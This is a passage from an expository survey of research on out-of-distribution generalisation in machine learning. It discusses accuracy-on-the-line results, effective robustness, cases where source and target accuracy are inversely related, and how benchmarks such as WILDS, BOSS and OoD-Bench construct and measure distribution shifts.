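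Accuracy can't go above 100%, which tends to bend any trend near the top of the scale. They therefore rescaled both axes with the *probit*, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a gain of a few points near the top counts as much as a gain of many points in the middle. After this rescaling, the points lay close to a straight line:

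Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | Difference between them | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | remade test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | separate collection | 456 | 0.995 |
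| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | separate collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs, pretrained models | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it. For pairs like these, once other models have established the line, researchers can predict a model's OOD accuracy well from its ID accuracy alone.

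The models ranged from simple classical methods to strong modern networks, and such a wide range of accuracies makes an R² close to 1 easier to reach. Someone choosing between the five best networks cares about small deviations at the top of the plot, which barely affect R².

*Accuracy on the Line* also found dataset pairs for which the linear relationship was weak. On Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node slides from five hospitals, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10's test images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. Giving the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, raised R² to 0.93.

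A simple model by Miller and colleagues suggests why a line appears at all. Suppose there are two classes, and the inputs of each form a round cloud in d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with spread σ. A linear classifier whose weights point in the direction u (a vector of length 1) has the rescaled accuracy

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = u·μ / σ

Now let the target stretch the centre by a factor α, move it by a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

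Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × u·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is the deviation from it. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so u·Δ is close to zero and every classifier is near the line.

This depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models learned, and a shortcut violates that assumption. If the apps from the sunny town learned to look for grass and the city has none, the shift removes a feature the apps use and does the most harm to those that rely on it most. The deviation is then not small, and it differs between models.

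### Effective robustness

Where the line holds, a high OOD accuracy may reflect nothing more than a high ID accuracy. *Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, subtracts the part that ID accuracy predicts. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

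The function β comes from fitting a line to a set of ordinary baseline models. They fit it on the logit scale, which works much like the probit. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

For an easy example, suppose that tests of many dog apps give w = 1 and b = −ln 3. Moving from the town to the city then divides the odds of a correct answer by three. Two new apps come along:

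| | Town accuracy | Odds in the town | Predicted odds in the city | Predicted city accuracy | Actual city accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 72% | −3 points |
| App B | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 56% | +6 points |

App A is 16 points more accurate than App B in the city, and its accuracy drops slightly less from town to city (18 points against 19). It is still the less robust app by this measure, because most apps with the same town accuracy do better in the city. App A is still the better choice for a dog owner in the city. A researcher might learn more from App B, since whatever its makers did differently could also help a more accurate app.

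A model's distance from a fitted line is a useful measure only when the line fits well. On Camelyon17, models with the same ID accuracy range from chance to 95% in OOD accuracy, so this distance is a poor indication of how unusual a model is.

### When the models have different training data

Effective robustness also requires agreement on which data are in-distribution (ID). Suppose one dog app learned from photographs of the town and another from photographs of a ski resort. Each app scores 90% in the place it learned from, 80% in the other place, and 70% in the city. Whichever place is used as the ID test, the app that learned from the other place appears more robust, because it reaches the same city accuracy from a lower ID accuracy.

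Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models seemed more robust over most of the range when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC.

Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from accuracy on both ID test sets. If x and y are a model's two ID accuracies, the line becomes a plane:

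logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

Multi-ID effective robustness is OOD accuracy minus β(x, y). Training additional models on mixtures of the two datasets gave many combinations of x and y for fitting the plane.

Most of the apparent differences then disappeared. Over four OOD test sets, the average effective robustness of models trained on part of LAION fell from 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only ID test to 0.00 with both ID tests. For YFCC models, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Adding the second ID accuracy also made scores on ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, much more predictable, raising R² from 0.216 to 0.982.

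The zero makes the fit look slightly better than it is, because the LAION models were used to fit the plane, and a fitted plane passes through the middle of its own data. Downloaded models that were not used in the fit provide a better check. For CLIP models that another group had trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. Some models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with a method meant to preserve robustness kept an average of 4.68 points. The team left open whether that gain was real, because it is unclear what counts as such a model's training distribution.

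This fits the earlier finding that renditions are largely in-distribution for models trained on LAION, which can be accounted for with a LAION test set but not with an ImageNet one. The remedy requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so nobody can apply it to a model whose developer keeps the data secret.

### Results from 172 dataset pairs

Miller and colleagues studied about a dozen shifts in detail. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied a broader set of 172 source-target pairs, formed from 36 image datasets covering ten tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet.

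Only some of the pairs showed a clear rising line. In other plots the points formed a vertical line, because the networks had nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different OOD accuracies. Some plots showed a flat line near zero, where nothing the networks learned from the source helped on the target. The rest showed no clear trend. ID accuracy is nearly useless for predicting OOD accuracy except in the plots with a rising line, where it is a good guide. A researcher with a new pair doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect.

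Wenzel and colleagues report that the ranking of networks on the target seemed largely random from one dataset pair to the next. This suggests that the vertical lines don't just mean the source test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If they did, the better networks should have scored highest on every target.

The results are more encouraging when averaged over all tasks. Among measures taken on source data, ID accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy. Accuracy on *other* OOD datasets for the same task predicted it even better, and still added information after adjustment for ID accuracy. Artificially corrupted source images, which are much easier to obtain than a second real dataset, added little.

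So results on some pairs do help to predict results on others. However, when a task had several remaining OOD datasets, Wenzel and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over all of them, and these datasets often came from the same benchmark. A network's average accuracy on a benchmark's clip art, paintings and sketches may well predict its accuracy on the same benchmark's photographs. That is weaker evidence that accuracy on a single target predicts accuracy on another, or that it is possible to predict accuracy on a target that someone else collected for another purpose.

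### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues found no plot in which networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. They concluded that anyone who wants a more robust model should mainly try to raise its ID accuracy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used to train them on Camelyon17. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained its final layer with ten new seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

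The ID accuracies varied so little that this pattern was sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained final layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of ID accuracies. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, which suggests that a model first learns features that work at every hospital and later learns ones that work only at the source hospitals.

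Teney and colleagues could also explain why Wenzel and colleagues had not seen these falling trends. When they kept only the final layers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the trends vanished and the points formed a vertical line. The networks differed in overall OOD accuracy, and those differences hid the trend within each network. In further experiments with ordinary training methods, Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

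Adding a shortcut to a model can produce this pattern, because the model gets better on the source, where the shortcut predicts the label, and worse on the target, where it is misleading. Teney and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

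An inverse relation between ID and target accuracy matters most when researchers select models. They usually keep the version with the highest ID accuracy and then test it on the target. If the relation is inverse, this discards the most robust versions untested, and readers can't detect the mistake from the published results. But Teney and colleagues don't know how common such cases are. The Camelyon17 models that showed the pattern most clearly were also ones they had deliberately trained to differ from one another, which researchers don't normally do.

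They suggest that the size of the shift partly determines which pattern appears. On a remade test set, target accuracy rises with ID accuracy. With a larger shift, more features that work on the source stop working on the target, so the trend weakens or reverses, and after an extreme shift no model does well. They call this ordering informal, but it implies that ID accuracy is least useful for predicting target accuracy on the distant pairs that cross-dataset tests often use.

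The same problem affects a popular method for estimating accuracy without target labels. When networks' source and target accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall on nearly the same line, so researchers can estimate target accuracy from agreement on unlabelled target inputs. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) tested this on data with a spurious correlation. Accuracy and agreement both formed moon shapes when plotted, with the agreement moon above the accuracy moon. Estimates based on agreement would therefore have been too high, presumably because networks that rely on the same spurious feature give the same wrong answers.

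### Does success on one target carry over to the next?

Effective robustness can be positive on one target and negative on another. If it usually had the same sign on both, a model that did surprisingly well on one target would probably do so on the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*.

The researchers tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used two families of openly available models: OPT, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and OLMo2, in three sizes from 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two large inference datasets, and tested it on the other and on six more datasets. They removed all examples labeled "neutral" because datasets differ in how they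 use that label. This left two possible answers, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Content | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the ID test) | image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
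| RTE | general sentence pairs | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | cases where three simple heuristics fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | examples that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | deceptive paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but did no better than chance on PAWS. A researcher who tested it only on MNLI would have concluded that it had learned to judge inferences. Comparisons between models also depend on the dataset. OPT and OLMo2 are within 2 points of each other on SNLI, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 22 on WNLI. The ten SQuAD models that Štefánik and colleagues ranked also changed order from one target to another.

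PAWS may exaggerate the contrast, since judging whether two sentences are paraphrases is a slightly different task from judging whether one follows from the other. But OLMo2 32B got 69.6% on PAWS with the same training examples, so the task was not impossible.

These scores can't show whether *robustness* carries over, because a model that is better at the task overall will tend to score higher on every test. To separate the two, Boglioni and colleagues saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, and scored each on all eight test sets. Scores on two OOD sets usually rise together during training because the model is learning the task. The researchers took three steps for each model to remove this common cause.

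1. For each OOD dataset d, fit a curve f that predicts a checkpoint's score on d from its ID score.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get a *residual*: e(d) = score on d − f(ID score).
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for two OOD datasets across checkpoints.

The result is a *partial correlation*. A residual is the effective robustness of one checkpoint, measured against the other checkpoints of the same model. If a checkpoint's ID score predicts 70% on SciTail and 60% on RTE, but it scores 73% and 62%, its residuals are +3 and +2 points. If most checkpoints have residuals with matching signs, the partial correlation is positive, and a checkpoint that does better than predicted on one dataset tends to do better than predicted on the other.

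When f is a straight line, the partial correlation follows from three ordinary ones:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the ID score. If r₁₂ is 0.8 and both r₁ and r₂ are 0.9, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. ID performance therefore explains all of the strong correlation between the OOD scores. Boglioni and colleagues mostly used flexible curves instead of straight lines and found that the choice made little difference.

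Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and they did not differ much between training on SNLI and training on MNLI. The researchers conclude that whether success on one test set goes with success on another depends on the model and the training data as well as on the two test sets.

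Part of this inconsistency may come from floor effects. OPT models stayed close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and the smaller ones also did on HANS. Their residuals there mostly reflect chance or a change in how often the model answers "yes", and neither should carry over consistently to other datasets. Successive checkpoints also resemble each other, so two scores that drift independently can appear strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

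The experiment has other limits. Boglioni and colleagues trained every model on at most 128 examples, and training on so few is often unstable. They tested only one task, and both model families are old and small compared with the models companies now deploy. They also could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining.

The result need not contradict Wenzel and colleagues' finding that other OOD datasets help to predict OOD accuracy even after adjusting for ID accuracy, because the two studies compare different things. Wenzel and colleagues compared many networks with different architectures and pretraining, and a network with better pretraining may do better on most targets. Boglioni and colleagues deliberately excluded such differences by comparing checkpoints of one model. Their tables still contain signs of differences between models. After training on 128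 SNLI examples, OLMo2 32B beat OLMo2 7B on all seven OOD datasets. It seems reasonable to expect a generally stronger model to stay ahead on a new target, but not to expect a fine-tuning run that did unusually well on one target to do so on the next.

### Opposite trends inside one target

Even a single target dataset can contain groups of examples that favour different models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in targets where accuracy on the line seems to hold. In one example, from the TerraIncognita wildlife camera pictures, models with higher ID accuracy did better across all the pictures from a new location but worse on a subset that included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

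*OODSelect* starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same source. It records which target examples each model gets right, then searches for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the correlation between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. Testing every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts it gradually. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to the chosen size.

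For each target, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. VLCS combines four of the image collections that Torralba and Efros compared in 2011. CivilComments is a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

| Target | Correlation on all examples | Largest inverse subset | Share of target | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
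|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

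For chest X-rays, the rising trend on the whole target comes from less than a quarter of the images. A hospital whose patients resembled the other three quarters might be better off with a model that scores lower on the source. However, chest X-rays are the only target where the inverse subset makes up more than half of the examples, and in PACS it is tiny. The preprint's abstract called the positive correlation "often" an artifact of pooling different examples. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be" one, which fits these results better.

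### Could the search create the effect?

A reported pattern is usually less trustworthy if it was found by searching for one. Suppose one dog app gets 90% of the town photographs right and another gets 80%. Among thousands of city photographs, the worse app will almost certainly get some right that the better one gets wrong. On a subset of only those photographs, the worse app would score 100% and the better one 0%, which could happen through luck alone.

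Salaudeen and colleagues' main safeguard is to test the subset on new models. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the worse models had been right by luck, the pattern would not appear in other models. A new model might still closely resemble an old one, so they also chose the subset using some families of architectures and tested it on others. For chest X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

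They also compared the OODSelect subsets with random subsets and subsets of the hardest examples, meaning those that most models got wrong, all of the same size. The random subsets kept the positive correlation, so small samples alone don't explain the effect. The hardest examples usually had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than pick out hard examples. This second comparison is less clear for some datasets. On VLCS, the 800 hardest examples had a correlation of −0.23 and the 800 that OODSelect chose had −0.33, a difference well within the margin of error.

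The rank correlations weaken two more cases, PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17. In both, they are positive for the subsets in the table, so a few models with extreme scores probably produced the negative values. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold with either measure, which is true of chest X-rays and CivilComments, whose subsets make up the largest shares of the target.

The effect in those two datasets is probably not an accident of the search, but its cause is harder to establish. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts, but a difference in labelling could produce the same effect. If some target labels follow a rule that the source labels don't, models that learned the source's rule best will get those examples wrong most often, and new models will show the same pattern. This is a real possibility for chest X-rays, given the labelling differences described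 earlier.

For vision-language models like CLIP, which had no training on the source datasets, accuracy on the subsets *rose* with accuracy on the source tests, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. The inverse relation therefore seems to come from something the other models learned from the source, which could be a shortcut or a labelling habit.

It is also hard to say what the chosen examples have in common. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of the examples were labeled with a less common condition of the lung lining, compared with 61% in the whole target, and the mix of sexes and races also differed somewhat. These differences are statistically significant but too small for a doctor to use them to identify which patients are at risk. Choosing the target examples farthest from the source images didn't find the inverse subsets either.

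OODSelect held out models but not examples. Its subsets are therefore lists of particular images, and the method doesn't show which images from another hospital would belong in them. A researcher who wants a result that applies to new data has to define the groups before looking at the models' answers, for example by separating infrared pictures from daylight ones, and then score every model on each group.

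## How systematic distribution-shift benchmarks compare

The designers of a systematic distribution-shift benchmark choose and document the shift before anyone tests a model on it, so when a score falls, researchers already have some idea of what changed. Designers mainly produce the shift by altering the inputs, splitting one dataset by a known attribute, or splitting it by real domains such as hospitals. A few have also drawn up rules for pairing separate datasets.

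### Altering the inputs

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise and other corruptions, such as changes in brightness or contrast. A noisy picture of a violin still shows a violin, so the label stays the same and an experimenter can compare a model's answers on the original and corrupted versions of one photograph. Both versions have the same labeller and the same mix of objects, so differences in these cannot explain a change in the model's answers, as they can in cross-dataset tests. Difficulty remains a possible explanation, since heavy noise can hide details that no model could recover.

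Other benchmarks alter something that a model might use as a shortcut. The Backgrounds Challenge and Waterbirds change an object's background. Colored MNIST sorts handwritten digits into two classes and colours them red or green, so that colour predicts the class. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a common version with three domains. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, so a model that used only colour would have those same accuracies.

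The designer can adjust these percentages, which is impossible with two datasets from the web. The same paper reports results with a fourth domain added. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the worst domain stayed far below the median. When colour disagreed with the label 80% of the time, which gave the data a second example of the reversal, accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the median. The models had failed partly because their training data contained no example of the reversal.

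The drawback of synthetic corruptions is that they can be unrealistic. Koh and colleagues cite findings that models can be robust to image corruptions but not to shifts across datasets, and that one method which improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting how well a model will perform on OOD data. The methods worked on datasets with synthetic corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but performed poorly on natural shifts. Some results do carry over to natural shifts. For example, training with added blur improved performance on naturally blurry photographs.

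### Splitting on a known attribute

BREEDS, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same broad classes for training and testing but different subclasses, without altering the images. For the dog app, this would mean training on terriers and spaniels and testing on poodles and greyhounds, with "dog" as the right answer for all four.

Because all the pictures come from one collection, the labelling rules should be much the same on both sides of the split. A drop suggests that the app learned what the training breeds look like instead of what dogs have in common. Poodles may also be harder to recognise than terriers, but the experimenter has plenty of labelled poodles and can easily check this by training a second model on some of them to get a reference score.

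An attribute split requires someone to have recorded the attribute, and it controls only that attribute. If most of the poodle pictures come from indoor dog shows, a split by breed also changes the background, but breed will be the only documented difference.

### Splitting by real domains

In WILDS, each example has a *domain* d as well as an input and a label. The domain might be a hospital, a camera or the person who wrote a review, and each has its own distribution P_d. The training and test distributions are mixtures of these:

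P_train = Σ_d q_d^train × P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test × P_d

The weights q give each domain's share of the data. Only the weights differ between training and testing. If 90% of the dog app's training photographs come from the town and 10% from the city, the training weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the app is tested only on city photographs, the test weights are 0 and 1.

That example is a *subpopulation shift*, in which every test domain occurs in training but in a different proportion. Models are usually scored on the domain where they do worst. In *domain generalisation*, the test domains are absent from training, and the usual score is an average. The WILDS wildlife task, for example, trains on photographs from more than 200 automatic cameras and tests on photographs from other cameras.

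Some WILDS datasets combine two kinds of shift. In FMoW, models look at satellite images and identify how people use the land. They train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 or later, and their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. The two shifts make each other worse. Koh and colleagues found no accuracy gap between regions until the test images also came from later years.

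They chose the datasets together with experts from each field, using three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. The split and the metric had to reflect a real use. Finally, the shift had to be possible to solve, so the training data cover several domains and record which example came from which. These scores are for ordinary training:

| Task | What changes | Metric | ID | OOD |
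|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 182 animal species | new cameras | macro-F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat | new countries | accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identify land use | later years, worst region | accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |

For wheat and land use, the ID score comes from models trained partly on data from the test domains, so harder test images can't explain those two gaps.

The first criterion limits what we can conclude from the size of the gaps, because Koh and colleagues left out real shifts they had examined that caused little or no drop. Many of the shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as moving to other product categories or later years, lowered scores only modestly. On records of New York police stops, models did worse for some racial groups and places, but training on those groups didn't help, so the researchers attributed the disparity to noisier data. They also left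 out a dataset on how proteins bind to DNA, even though it did show a gap, partly because they couldn't train one model that worked for all the cell types.

WILDS shows how much real shifts can harm performance, but not how often they do. Its average gap is not a good estimate of how much performance usually drops when a model moves to a new hospital or country, because the designers chose shifts that cause large drops. That choice makes sense for comparing training methods, since large gaps leave room for improvement.

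A domain label also identifies where data came from without specifying how it differs from other data. Wildlife cameras, for example, differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and how often each animal walks past. In this respect, a domain split resembles a cross-dataset test more than it resembles ImageNet-C. Unlike a cross-dataset test on a single pair of datasets, it covers many domains, so a result doesn't depend on one pair.

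### Pairing separate datasets by rule

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, criticized researchers for choosing language datasets by popularity. Studies of sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive, negative or neutral, often paired IMDb with SST, although both consist of film reviews. Yuan and colleagues used a language encoder to convert each text into a vector, averaged the vectors for each dataset, and measured the similarity between the averages on a scale up to 100. IMDb and SST scored 84.6, one of the highest values for any pair.

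The BOSS benchmark selects its datasets by a fixed procedure. The source dataset must be large and varied, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task. The target datasets must come from different kinds of text and have low similarity to the source. Among the remaining candidates, the procedure favours those on which a model trained on the source loses the most performance.

The sentiment comparison started with seven datasets. Two had no neutral class, and two were too small to serve as the source, the dataset used for training. Amazon was chosen as the source because its reviews cover 29 product categories. T5-large, a medium-sized language model, was trained on Amazon and tested on all the other datasets.

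| Dataset | Kind of text | Average length | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.9% | source |
| DSC | product reviews | 130 | 86.0 | 95.6% | none |
| IMDb | film reviews | 229 | 36.7 | 92.7% | none |
| Yelp | product reviews | 132 | 49.2 | 89.3% | none |
| SST | film reviews | 19 | 33.7 | 75.2% | target |
| SemEval | tweets | 20 | 24.7 | 49.9% | target |
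| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to fool models | 14 | 57.3 | 47.4% | target |

Similarity to Amazon was a poor predictor of how much T5's performance dropped. DynaSent is the second most similar to Amazon of the six candidates, yet T5 did worst on it. IMDb is about as dissimilar to Amazon as SST is, yet T5 did slightly better on IMDb than on Amazon. In practice, the datasets seem to have been chosen mostly by the size of the drop.

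A procedure that selects for large drops will also select for hard data. The three targets have by far the shortest texts, which give any model less information, while IMDb and DSC are probably easier because they have no neutral examples. The procedure does not require a reference score, but Yuan and colleagues' tests of larger language models provide a rough substitute. With a few Amazon examples in its prompt, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.2% on DynaSent, 30 points more than T5, so most of T5's errors there were avoidable. But on SST it scored 75.1%, the same as T5, and the best of the large models reached only 77.2%. Much of T5's 16-point drop on SST may therefore come from harder texts.

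The complete benchmark has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. Accuracy on the line held for sentiment and for finding names in text. In question answering, out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rose slowly at first and much faster once in-distribution (ID) scores were high. On toxic comments that an automated attack had rewritten, models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores.

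In natural language inference, the relation was mainly V-shaped, with OOD accuracy falling before it rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn a shortcut, such as counting shared words, and later learn the task. But on ANLI, their example of this pattern, accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three answers would give about 33%. T5-large finished at 36.2% on ANLI and 37.1% on another of the three inference targets. Here, preferring the targets with the largest drops led to the floor effects described earlier.

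Five methods for improving robustness did not consistently beat ordinary training. Large language models generally did worse than fine-tuned smaller models on the source datasets but better on most of the target datasets. Yuan and colleagues warn that it is unclear which of these targets are out-of-distribution for a large language model, since its pretraining data may have included them.

### Two kinds of shift

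Identifying large performance drops doesn't show what caused them. *OoD-Bench*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, proposes a way to measure what kind of shift separates two datasets, based on features that don't determine the label, such as the background behind a dog. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the datasets, such as snow that never appears in training. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but relate differently to the label, such as grass that usually accompanies dogs in one dataset but rarely does in the other.

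Let p be the source distribution, q the target distribution and z a feature. For features with separate values, the definitions are

diversity shift = ½ × Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ × Σ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values of z found in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift each range from 0 to 1. Suppose half of the town's photographs show grass and half show a street, while half of a ski resort's show grass and half show snow. Streets and snow each appear in only one place, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If 90% of the town's grass photographs contain a dog but only 20% of the resort's do, the correlation shift is ½ × √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.35.

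For real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart and apply the formulas to the features it learns. The estimates were sensible on Colored MNIST. As the researchers adjusted the link between colour and label in the test data to match the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, while diversity shift stayed at 0. Adding blue, a colour absent from training, raised diversity shift to 0.93.

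The definitions assume that both datasets follow the same labelling rule. Separately collected datasets often don't, as the chest X-rays showed. The method would then count a disagreement between labellers as correlation shift, because it can detect only that similar images have different labels.

Most existing benchmarks contain mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST and an altered version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised training methods with ordinary training and found that none was consistently better on both groups of datasets. They recommend testing every method on both groups.

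Their ranking of individual methods is less reliable. A method gains a point for each dataset where it beats ordinary training by more than the error bar and loses a point where it falls short by more than that. MMD tied for first on the diversity datasets even though its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training. It gained 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points on three datasets and lost 4.3 on another. The researchers say that the ranking does not show which method is definitely better.

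### Several shifts at once

Real data can contain both kinds of shift together. In January 2025, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built such combinations from datasets that record several attributes of each image. One of these, dSprites, contains squares, ellipses and hearts. The label is the shape, and the images also vary in object colour, background colour and size. The researchers used three basic shifts:

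- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute goes with the label in 99% of the training images, for example because squares are usually red.
- *Low data drift*: some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- *Unseen data shift*: some values are missing from training.

In the test images, every combination of attributes is equally common. Different attributes can shift in different ways. For example, squares might usually be red in training while green backgrounds are missing. Five datasets of this kind gave 33 source-target pairs each, and three WILDS datasets added three more, for a total of 168. The study compared 26 methods and models.

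Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average, but spurious correlation was so much harder than the others that adding a second shift to it barely lowered accuracy. Spurious correlation alone was also harder than the other two shifts combined.

Jeon and colleagues also report that a method which helps with one shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict *OoD-Bench*. The two studies may disagree because they compared different things. Much of the improvement in Jeon and colleagues' study came from pretraining and random changes to the training images. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of a plain network, ResNet18, from 62.4% to 81.5% on the five controlled datasets. The random changes raised ResNet18's accuracy even when there was no shift. A technique that makes a model better at everything will help consistently across shifts, but its effective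 robustness could still be zero.

The abstract ranks these random image changes best overall on both synthetic and real data, but the evidence for this is weak on the three WILDS datasets. With pretraining, the four versions averaged 68.3%, against 67.8% for the next best group of specialised methods. Without pretraining, all four did worse than plain ResNet18. General image-and-text models, which were not trained on the source data, averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on the WILDS ones, so a high score under controlled shifts evidently did not guarantee a high score on specialised real images.

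### Shortcuts that keep working

A model's shortcuts may still work under a documented shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that this is true of most popular benchmarks. They call such benchmarks *misspecified* because they can't reveal the reliance on shortcuts that researchers use them to test for.

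*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, states that in a good benchmark, correlations between the label and features that don't cause it must either reverse or become sufficiently weak in the target.

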